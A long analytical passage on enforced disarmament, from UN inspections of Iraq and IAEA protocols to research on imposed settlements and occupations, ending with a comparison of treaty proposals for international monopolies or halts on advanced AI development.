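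Surveys conducted after Saddam's fall found no such jump. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that his government had manipulated the 1999 data. Iraqi officials had a motive to manipulate it and had supplied the interviewers. The later surveys relied on mothers' memories of deaths years earlier, but several of them agree, and only the 1999 survey differs. Nobody disputes the malnutrition, the collapse of wages or the decay of water supplies, but there is no reliable figure for the deaths the sanctions caused.

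### Return and invasion

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff lent by governments. France, Russia and China abstained from the vote, and Iraq refused to admit the inspectors. Iraq agreed to admit them in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In November the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply.

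Blix now led UNMOVIC. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003 his inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles by the time the inspectors left. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, reported on 7 March that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix asked for several more months. The United States and Britain could not get the Council to authorise war, and on 20 March they invaded without its approval.

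The British government argued that Iraq's breach of Resolution 687 had revived the 1990 authorisation to use force. Molander had made nearly the same argument in 1992, when he thought that Iraq's breach could justify force without a new Security Council decision. But he had in mind air strikes or military escorts for inspectors, and he wrote that such action "could certainly not take the massive character" of the war over Kuwait.

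### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the United States, Britain and Australia sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who had been deputy to Ekéus and Butler, led the group when it published its final report in autumn 2004. The group concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up its biological weapons programme when UNSCOM demolished the factory in 1996. The group found some chemical shells from before 1991 but no stockpile.

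The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume some of this work once the sanctions ended. The evidence for that is weaker, because the group found no written plan and relied largely on interviews with detained officials and with Saddam himself.

Most of the disarmament took place within about a year of the ceasefire, but Iraq was not believed, mainly because of how it had disarmed. Resolution 687 required destruction under supervision, but in the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared and kept few records. When it told the inspectors in March 1992, it could not prove how much it had destroyed. Every later admission, especially those of 1995, suggested that there was more to find. Kamel told UNSCOM that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons, which was close to the truth, but UNSCOM kept the interview confidential and had little reason to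 trust him.

The inspectors compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could show it had used or destroyed, which made any unexplained difference look like evidence of remaining weapons. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had not accounted for some 6,500 chemical bombs. A few weeks later he warned against concluding that they existed, but governments that expected to find weapons did so. Molander had noticed the same habit in 1992 among governments that supplied intelligence. They readily accepted new discoveries but tended to keep their own estimates when inspectors found nothing.

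Saddam contributed to the misjudgement because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. According to the Survey Group, his own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records, adds that the leadership struggled to make its own officials cooperate after years of ordering them to hide things.

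### The comparison with Versailles

| | Germany after 1919 | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Officers of the victorious armies | Experts on loan from many governments, and from 2002 UN employees |
| What the victors restricted | The size of the army and most heavy weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles |
| What compliance was meant to earn | Allied withdrawal from the Rhineland | An end to the oil embargo |
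| How inspection ended | The Allies withdrew the IMCC in 1927, although they knew of violations | Inspectors left ahead of American attacks in 1998 and 2003 |

Molander called the terms for Iraq much less punitive than the Treaty of Versailles. That is true of the weapons clauses, but the Allies lifted their blockade of Germany in July 1919, while the embargo on Iraq lasted nearly thirteen years.

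He also presented the inspections as impartial, since Ekéus and several of his staff came from countries outside the coalition. Their nationalities gave UNSCOM an advantage over the IMCC, because Iraq could not dismiss a Swede as easily as Germany had dismissed French generals. But Molander also wrote that UNSCOM relied on the intelligence services of the major powers and recruited its nuclear weapons experts from the laboratories of nuclear-armed states. The eavesdropping reported in 1999 exploited that dependence. Butler, unlike Ekéus, came from a coalition country, Australia, which had sent warships to the Gulf in 1991.

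Molander's boldest prediction was that Saddam's survival in power would guarantee Iraq's disarmament, because no government would want to relax controls on a leader like him. Saddam stayed in power, but support for the controls eroded. Russia and France wanted to collect debts and pursue oil contracts, reports of dying children embarrassed the governments involved, and Washington's talk of removing Saddam made the disarmament terms look like a pretext.

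The Security Council's rules favoured the states determined to enforce Iraq's disarmament, whereas the British veto in the 1920s had favoured reluctant enforcers. The sanctions continued until the Council voted to end them, so the United States could keep them in place with its veto, while France and Russia could only stop helping. Britain and the United States continued enforcement alone against a country that had mostly disarmed.

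Resolution 687 also called Iraq's disarmament a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, as Part V of the Treaty of Versailles had presented Germany's disarmament as a step towards disarmament by all countries. Molander warned that the Security Council now had a responsibility to pursue this goal and should remember how the League of Nations had failed. More than thirty years later, the Middle East still has no zone free of these weapons.

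### Stronger inspection that states chose

The discoveries of 1991 embarrassed the IAEA as well as Iraq, because the agency's inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency was good at checking declared material but poorly equipped to find anything undeclared, as Iraq and then North Korea had shown. At the end of 1993 it began a programme to correct this. It could introduce some measures, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery, under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. So in May 1997 the agency's governing board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that states could add to their inspection agreements.

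A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on its exports of sensitive equipment. According to an IAEA factsheet, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 or even two hours' notice and can take samples elsewhere. Iraq had to accept much more, since UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice.

Hiroshima for Peace, a Hiroshima prefecture project, quotes the draft conclusions of a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, which call joining the Additional Protocol "the sovereign decision of any State" but add that the protocol is binding once in force. Australia was the first to bring one into force, in December 1997. States without nuclear weapons that join must accept every provision, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which measures they will allow. NTI (2021) notes that the protocols of the five and of India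 differ considerably from the model. The American protocol excludes anything that touches on national security and took effect only in 2009. The State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* credits the American offer to accept a protocol with making a strong text possible and persuading many other states to sign early. The State Department had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits a long-standing grievance about unequal inspection.

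Some states had reasons for signing beyond the protocol itself. Libya signed in March 2004, three months after giving up its weapons programme under American and British pressure. Since 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology have made the protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition of selling uranium enrichment equipment.

At the end of 2024, 155 states had signed an additional protocol and 143 had one in force (IAEA, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*). The IAEA counted 144 in force in June 2025. In June 2026 the EU congratulated Guinea and Somalia on joining that year (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026), which would bring the total to 146. The IAEA has concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use.

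At the end of 2024, 47 states had an ordinary inspection agreement but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not signed the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. It could stop because it had never ratified the protocol.

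Iraq signed an Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement in October 2008, and the protocol came into force on 10 October 2012. Iraq also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for the United States and Britain as much as for Iraq. In December 2010 the Security Council ended the weapons restrictions it had imposed in 1991. These changes only partly put Iraq on an equal footing with the states that had controlled its disarmament. It now has a vote alongside the other parties to the chemical convention, but its nuclear obligations are still stricter than those of the Council's five permanent members.

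## What comparative research says about imposed and voluntary settlements

Iraq signed its Additional Protocol in 2008, while American troops were still in the country. Political scientists disagree about how much such a signature proves. Some think weaker states consent because the strongest state has accepted limits on itself. Others think weaker states sign because stronger states have removed their previous alternative. A third group has counted outcomes after occupations, ceasefires and forced changes of government, and its results don't fit either view neatly.

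### Why a winner might limit itself

The American political scientist John Ikenberry considers the choices of a state that has just won a major war. It can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their own disputes, or try to use its temporary advantage to build an order that they accept. Building such an order is attractive because accepted rules take little effort to enforce and may last after the winner's advantage has shrunk. But the weaker and defeated states have to believe that the winner won't later dominate or abandon them.

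In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry describes a strategy of restraint in which the winner ties its power to institutions that limit how it can use that power. The other states commit themselves to rules that mostly suit the winner, and in return they get a say and some assurance that it will stay. He was arguing against neorealists, who explain states' behavior by the distribution of power among them and who expected America's alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat had gone. That hadn't happened when he wrote, and he credits the binding effect of the institutions.

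The settlement in Western Europe fits this account fairly well. France gave up its controls on Germany only after the North Atlantic Treaty had committed the United States to France's defence, and France also bound itself to the coal and steel treaty for fifty years. But the United States has often been reluctant to bind itself. It stayed out of the League of Nations, kept a veto in the Security Council and excluded national security from its own agreement on nuclear inspection.

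Ikenberry's theory also barely covers the years before the bargain. West Germany gained its vote after four years of Allied rule, so the Allies won the consent of a government they had helped to create.

### Joining and still losing

The go-it-alone power that Gruber describes in *Ruling the World* gives a less friendly explanation for the same signatures.

A state can join a bloc freely and still end up worse off than before. Suppose three states start with 10 units of welfare each, and two of them form a bloc.

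| | Founder A | Founder B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bloc | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B form the bloc without C | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| C joins | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Once the bloc exists, C joins because it would have 4 outside and 6 inside. An observer who saw only that decision would conclude that C had gained 2, and a lawyer would find no threat or force. But C has lost 4 since the start. The founders could give C those 4 units and still have 13 each, the same as they would have had without it. They have no reason to, because C will join anyway.

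The founders' figures in the middle row matter as much as C's. If A and B would have only 8 each without C, they would not go ahead alone, and C could refuse and keep its 10 or hold out for more. Gruber's argument therefore requires that the founders gain even if the others stay away, in which case the founders don't need to threaten C or even think about it.

His main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had already opened their markets to each other in 1989, which left Mexico worse off if it stayed outside, and in 1990 Mexico sought its own agreement. Mexico's reformers may also have wanted free trade for its own sake, in which case they did not value the old situation very highly. Nobody can observe the number 10 directly, and Krasner's line between coercion and imposition had the same problem.

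The choice of starting year also causes problems. By Gruber's test, West Germany gained from joining the European Coal and Steel Community, but the test compares membership with the controls the Allies had already imposed.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a review of Gruber's book, Richard Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insight into why states join such bodies when balance-of-power thinking implies they should stay out. But he rejected Gruber's explanation of why states have become less inclined to balance against the strong and why institutions have multiplied.

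If states could again stay out without losing much, Ikenberry would expect members to want to remain, because he thinks they joined in response to the leader's restraint. Gruber, who thinks they joined because the alternative was worse, would expect them to leave or ask for better terms.

### Sur on security, and two older cases

Serge Sur, a French jurist and then deputy director of the UN's disarmament research institute, argued in the conclusion to the volume edited by Tanner that limits on arms survive when they match the limited state's own view of its security. Otherwise, he wrote, they are "doomed to disappear". Whether the limits began in a negotiation or a defeat matters less. In a negotiated treaty, each state judges for itself how much protection it can give up, but a defeated state has to accept the victors' judgement.

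Sur also doubted that imposed limits fail because they are too harsh. They may fail because they are harsh enough to be resented while the victors lack the means to enforce them. He thought the discrimination was often smaller than it looked. For example, Versailles banned Germany from having poison gas, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol extended restrictions on gas to other states. But this example overstates the similarity, because the protocol banned only the use of gas, and its members could still make it.

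Sur's claim is hard to test without arguing in a circle. If the only evidence that a limit suited a state is that the state kept it, no case could disprove the claim. Japan and Sweden are useful test cases because their leaders explained at the time why they thought more weapons would make them less safe. Iraq is a problem for the claim, at least over a decade or so, because it still lacked the banned weapons in 2003 even though Saddam Hussein apparently hoped to revive some of the programmes.

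Enforced disarmament is older than the cases in Tanner's volume. Philip Towle, a British specialist in arms control, traced its history from Napoleon's campaigns to the Gulf War in *Enforced Disarmament* (1997).

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, and a convention of September 1808 limited its army to 42,000 men for ten years and prohibited a militia. French garrisons stayed in three fortresses on the Oder. Prussian officers evaded the limit by sending some trained soldiers home and calling up recruits in their place, though this produced far fewer reservists than people later claimed. Prussia openly broke the limit only in 1813, after Napoleon had lost his army in Russia, and most of the troops it fielded that summer were newly raised. With this precedent in mind, the Allies in 1919 required ordinary German soldiers to serve for twelve years, so that the army could not pass large numbers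 of men through its ranks.

Russia's case began with the Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856. The treaty barred both Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on the Black Sea or fleets in it, apart from a few small vessels. The ban applied to both, but the Ottomans could keep warships nearby in the Mediterranean and Russia could not. In October 1870, while France was losing a war to Prussia, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by these limits. A conference in London abolished them a few months later, after declaring that no state could release itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent.

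The same peace settlement barred Russia from fortifying the Åland Islands in the Baltic. The islands later passed to Finland, which in 1921 accepted a wider ban along with its title to them. That ban is still in force. The Black Sea clauses exposed Russia's southern coast, whereas the Åland ban was a much smaller burden on Finland and reassured Sweden, which had wanted the islands. Sur had this sort of difference in mind, although Finland, unlike Russia in 1856, was not a defeated state when it accepted the ban.

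### What followed military occupations

In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), Edelstein tried to establish how often occupations succeed. He drew cases from the wars since 1815 in the Correlates of War, a standard data set, and added occupations that had not followed a war. He counted only temporary control by a state that did not claim the territory permanently, which excluded colonies and annexations. He also left out short interventions, wartime occupations such as Germany's of France, and occupations run by the United Nations.

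Edelstein judged 24 finished occupations by how well the occupier had protected its interests after leaving and whether the result justified the cost. He found seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. He then sorted the cases by what threatened the territory.

| Threat to the occupied territory | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign danger that the occupier and the population both recognised | 6 | 1 | 0 |
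| Divisions inside the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Edelstein argues that occupations need time to succeed, but the longer they last, the more the population resents them and the more the occupier wants to leave. A common enemy makes both sides more patient, and so does a population's need for help with rebuilding. Five of the seven populations that wanted such help were occupied successfully, while eleven of the thirteen occupations where people did not need it failed.

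A believable promise to leave also helps, but Edelstein thinks fixed deadlines do harm, because opponents wait for them to pass. He prefers handing back power in stages in return for cooperation, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943 and in West Germany from 1949. It made little difference whether occupiers ruled directly or through local officials.

Seven of the occupations aimed only to keep the country from becoming a threat. These are the closest to the controls on Germany after 1919, and one of them succeeded. Of the seventeen that also tried to rebuild the country's politics and economy, nine succeeded at least partly. Their better record may be due to the period rather than their ambition, since six of the seven occupations that Edelstein counts as successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

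The one success from another period was the Allied occupation of northern France after Napoleon's final defeat. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain occupied the area in 1815 and left in 1818, two years before the treaty required them to. They then admitted France to their consultations but secretly renewed their alliance against it.

Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, cites the occupation of France as evidence against Edelstein, since no outside enemy threatened France and the occupying army avoided coercive methods. He argues that the local elite matters most, because cooperating hurts its members politically at home. An occupier succeeds by leaving them only the choice to accept or refuse its terms, which makes the moderates commit themselves. Adenauer faced a similar choice in 1949, when he could join the Ruhr Authority or watch the Allies keep dismantling factories.

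Marcum's data set has 137 occupations between 1815 and 2003, more than five times as many as Edelstein's, but covers only those that followed wars between states. His unit of analysis is the occupying power, so an occupation by several states may appear more than once. In *Occupational Hazards* (2011), a book that developed from the article, Edelstein uses 26 cases and still finds more failures than successes.

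These judgements involve a lot of discretion. Edelstein describes the Germany that Allied troops entered in 1918 as destroyed by war, although nearly all the fighting in the west had been in France and Belgium. He admits that his ratings are subjective but doubts that changing a few of them would alter his conclusions.

### Ceasefires under pressure

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, compared interstate ceasefires that the two sides had reached by themselves with "unnatural" ones reached under outside pressure. The unnatural ones were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires also lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way. Werner and Yuen explain these results by arguing that a government returns to war if it expects to get better terms by fighting, and that monitoring or penalties will often not be enough to stop it.

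This finding by Werner and Yuen concerns outsiders who stop a war before it has produced a clear result, so it doesn't show that imposed settlements in general don't last. The victors of 1945 imposed terms because the result was clear. If anything, the finding about one-sided wars suggests that a decisive victor's terms should be more stable.

Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, revised the result by separating diplomatic, economic and military pressure in a study of ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-term effect. Outsiders may press hardest in particular kinds of war, which would distort the comparison. Pechenkina therefore also matched similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held. She reasons that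 any pressure leaves at least one side dissatisfied, but severe pressure makes another war so damaging that this side will try to renegotiate instead.

By that reasoning, a defeated state can stay peaceful for years without accepting the terms. Germany did roughly this in the 1920s, bargaining over the details of its disarmament while its army evaded them.

### Changing the loser's government

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied every period of peace after a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. After allowing for other influences, such as changes in the balance of power and earlier conflicts, they found that peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. The effect faded if the victor had installed a puppet but not if it had installed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference.

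By this measure, the occupations of Germany and Japan protected against another war better than any treaty limit on weapons. But Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiled imposed changes of government over two centuries and found that they did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target. They also made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely.

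The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lo and colleagues compared the ends of wars between states, while research on imposed regime change usually also includes foreign-backed coups without such a war, as in Iran in 1953. A victor that has destroyed an enemy's army and occupied its capital has gained much more than a new government. Using a broader set of cases, Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that imposing a government damaged relations with the target more often than it improved them. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that usually opposes military intervention, reviewed this literature and concluded that regime-change operations rarely achieve their goals.

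Installing a lasting democracy is also difficult. In *Forced to Be Free*, Jonathan Monten and Alexander Downes examined seventy changes of government that foreign states imposed in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections led to democracy only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. In the shorter *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, they report that democracy increased little on average in the targeted countries compared with similar countries that had been left alone. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships.

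Downes and Monten attribute the success of democracy in Germany and Japan partly to their industrial economies and low ethnic and linguistic diversity. They exclude countries such as France and the Netherlands, where the Allies restored a democracy that Germany had overthrown, because these cases provide little evidence about building a new one. The states that are easiest to overthrow tend to be poor and weak, and such states have the worst prospects for democracy afterwards.

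### The limits of this evidence

The number of cases is small, and Edelstein did not run a standard significance test on his tables because some cells would have held too few occupations. Nearly all the occupations he counts as successes date from the 1940s, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a common enemy from the decade's other conditions, such as American wealth and the scale of the defeat.

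Victors also don't choose at random which states to control. Few wars have led to formal arms limits, and Tanner's reasons include that the victor may fully occupy the loser, the fighting may already have destroyed the loser's weapons, or the victory may be too limited. Britain beat Argentina in the Falklands in 1982 but had neither the power nor the wish to restrict Argentina's forces afterwards. Arms limits therefore appear mainly when a victor is strong enough to dictate terms but has left the loser with a state and an army, so it would be unwise to apply the results to undefeated states.

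Peace and control are also different outcomes, and the statistical studies mostly measure peace. Either can last without the other.

| Settlement | How long the military limits lasted | What happened between the former enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1808 | Less than five years | War in 1813 |
| Russia in the Black Sea, 1856 | About fourteen years | No war with Britain or France for six decades, but war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877 |
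| Germany, 1919 | Openly broken from 1935 | War in 1939 |
| Italy, 1947 | Dropped by the Western powers in 1951 | Allies in NATO from 1949 |
| Finland, 1947 | Mostly until 1990 | No further war |
| Iraq, 1991 | Until 2010 | Bombing in 1993 and 1998, invasion in 2003 |

Italy had one of the shortest periods of control and one of the most secure peaces. The limits on Iraq lasted nearly twenty years and did not prevent another war. Researchers would rate Italy's settlement a success if they counted years without war, but a failure if they counted years of compliance.

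None of these statistical studies compares a limit that victors imposed with a similar limit that a state chose for itself. Ikenberry and Gruber discuss voluntary institutions, but they rely on a few detailed histories. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a country that has been under both kinds of limit, such as West Germany, or Finland, which signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while already under an imposed ban on atomic weapons.

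## What AI proposals would require of states that stay outside

Finland and West Germany were parties to the treaties that limited their weapons, but recent proposals for controlling advanced AI would also affect states that had signed nothing. Some proposals would create an international AI monopoly, in which only one internationally governed body may develop the most capable systems. Others call for an AI halt, under which no one, not even an international body, may develop AI beyond a set limit.

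Neither a monopoly nor a halt works if a capable state can stay out, because the monopoly would have a competitor and the halt would give the lead to whoever ignored it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let others continue, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. All four main contributors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California.

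Most of the proposals start with computer chips, much as the planners of 1946 started with uranium. Developers train the largest AI systems on thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few governments can therefore deny chips to a state that has not joined any agreement. Many of the limits on training are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

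### One body with the sole right to develop advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on training, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal estimates that by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount.

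Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and check that other members did the same. They would also ban exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that had not signed, and to signatories that broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues thought the United States and China might lead the project, but wanted an early and credible promise that every other country could join.

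A laggard, meaning a state that does not lead in advanced AI and could not quickly build the leading systems itself, would share in MAGIC's results if it joined, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. But it might have no scientists in the laboratory, because the plan would, for security, have many states join the ban and few take part in the most advanced research. A neutral place such as Singapore would host the laboratory.

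The proposal contains no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the plan and gives MAGIC the extra task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The paper also promises "democratic oversight", but that is hard to judge without knowing who would vote. Hausenloy and colleagues also left aside whether governments would agree to the plan. They thought it could begin with national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries.

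In the same period, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft treaty language for a worldwide moratorium. Andrea Miotti, one of the three who proposed MAGIC, now runs the campaign group ControlAI and prioritizes a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He called on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it globally, and seek an international agreement.

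The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow only an international joint laboratory to develop and run very high-risk AI. It would ban all development of extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures existed.

### A monopoly in which the United States has most of the votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the Oxford-based research group Forethought, is much more specific about ownership. It proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and says many of the details are probably wrong.

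The group Forethought proposes would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought leaves out China because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. It concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

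| Who would own it | Share of the equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23% | Governments only |
| All countries "in good standing", by number and by population | 10% | Unclear, since seats on the board go to countries with more than 1% of the investment |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other members could not outvote it on any decision. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to reach the two-thirds threshold. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the condition about founding members, so under that text the United States could win a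 major vote with the support of later members and none of the other founders.

Forethought defends this as necessary to reach an agreement. It argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over a small number of decisions, including when to deploy a model and what rules the AI must follow, while the United States runs the project from day to day. Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would hold kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted models.

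A laggard that joined the treaty would vote, share in profits and be able to buy the best chips, but it would need approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP. A laggard that did not join could be a non-party "in good standing" if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would then receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products, but the plan lists the right to buy frontier chips only for members. Any other state would lose all AI-related trade.

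Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of states in good standing. The UN Charter already entitles those states to this, at least with regard to force. Deciding which states were in good standing would be one of the members' major decisions, and a state would have no say in its own standing unless its equity gave it a vote.

The treaty would be interim. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The states that stayed out would have promised not to build AGI, and by then they would be negotiating with its owners.

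### A halt run by the United States and China

MIRI's plan would stop everyone, including the two states leading it, from building artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues define this as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They first issued the plan in November 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

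The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach that level in about a week, so a university in France or Brazil might need permission from Washington and Beijing for a modest project. Any group of chips larger than sixteen H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips, because these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer resources.

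The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. They would decide by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the monitoring, and either could veto that body's actions. They could also invite other countries to join the Council. Until invited, the other parties could recommend changes, raise complaints and attend a review conference every three years, but not vote. Amendments would take effect for all parties once the Council agreed on them. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have more say, since they had a vote on extending it.

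A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the Council's approval, and the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block inspections on its own territory. No other party could do this. To check the two countries' compliance, Scher and colleagues rely instead on their intelligence services. Each country would run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body knew.

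States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make AI chips. Sales to them of other advanced chips would require permission, and the definition of these chips is broad enough to include many of the processors in ordinary electronics. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say the parties could cut this off too.

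Article XII goes further by allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is building superintelligence or is about to try. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, publicly explain its aim and stop once the danger has passed. It may not use the action as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory.

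A party would not need the Council's permission to strike. The Council would review the strike afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed. The parties would promise not to treat a proper strike as aggression and not to retaliate, but a non-party that was hit would have made no such promise.

Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that suffers an armed attack. Lawyers have long disputed how far ahead of an attack a state may act. Using self-defence to justify a strike on a training run in another country would stretch the idea a long way. Article XII of the proposed agreement also refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the agreement, although they would never have accepted it.

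Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The Iraqi case is awkward for a rule about credible evidence, because Iraq had by then lost nearly all of its banned weapons. They answer that states will strike in self-defence whatever a treaty provides, and that it is better to set out when states may do so and what limits apply.

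A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them. Afterwards it would be subject to Article XII like any other non-party. The same rules would apply to the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine who would make either of them surrender its chips.

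The halt could eventually turn into a monopoly. Scher and colleagues mention a single AI development project under global monitoring as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

### The draft on the book's website

People often confuse MIRI's agreement with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts share much of their wording, including the training limits, Article XII and the terms for leaving, but they distribute power very differently.

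In the book's draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the treaty. Every party would have one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. A council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states could order an inspection by simple majority. No state would have a veto on the council, so the other members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site against that government's wishes. Any party could block an amendment by objecting to it.

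*If Anyone Builds It* is blunter about states that stay out. Article I gives only parties the right to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and to carry out AI work that is acceptable only under supervision. It denies non-parties these rights "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Those states would not have agreed to this, but they could gain a vote by joining, which is not possible under MIRI's agreement.

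### Weaker states pressing the leaders

ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company, have proposed that middle powers act together to prevent any state from building superintelligence, even if the superpowers leading the race do not cooperate at first. Otherwise, a country that cannot seriously compete may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower still respects its sovereignty after winning the race. It would also have little or no control over whether that superpower's AI was safe.

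Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls their paper admirably honest about what this would take, which by his account includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because control over AI matters too much to its strategy and defying foreigners would easily win support at home.

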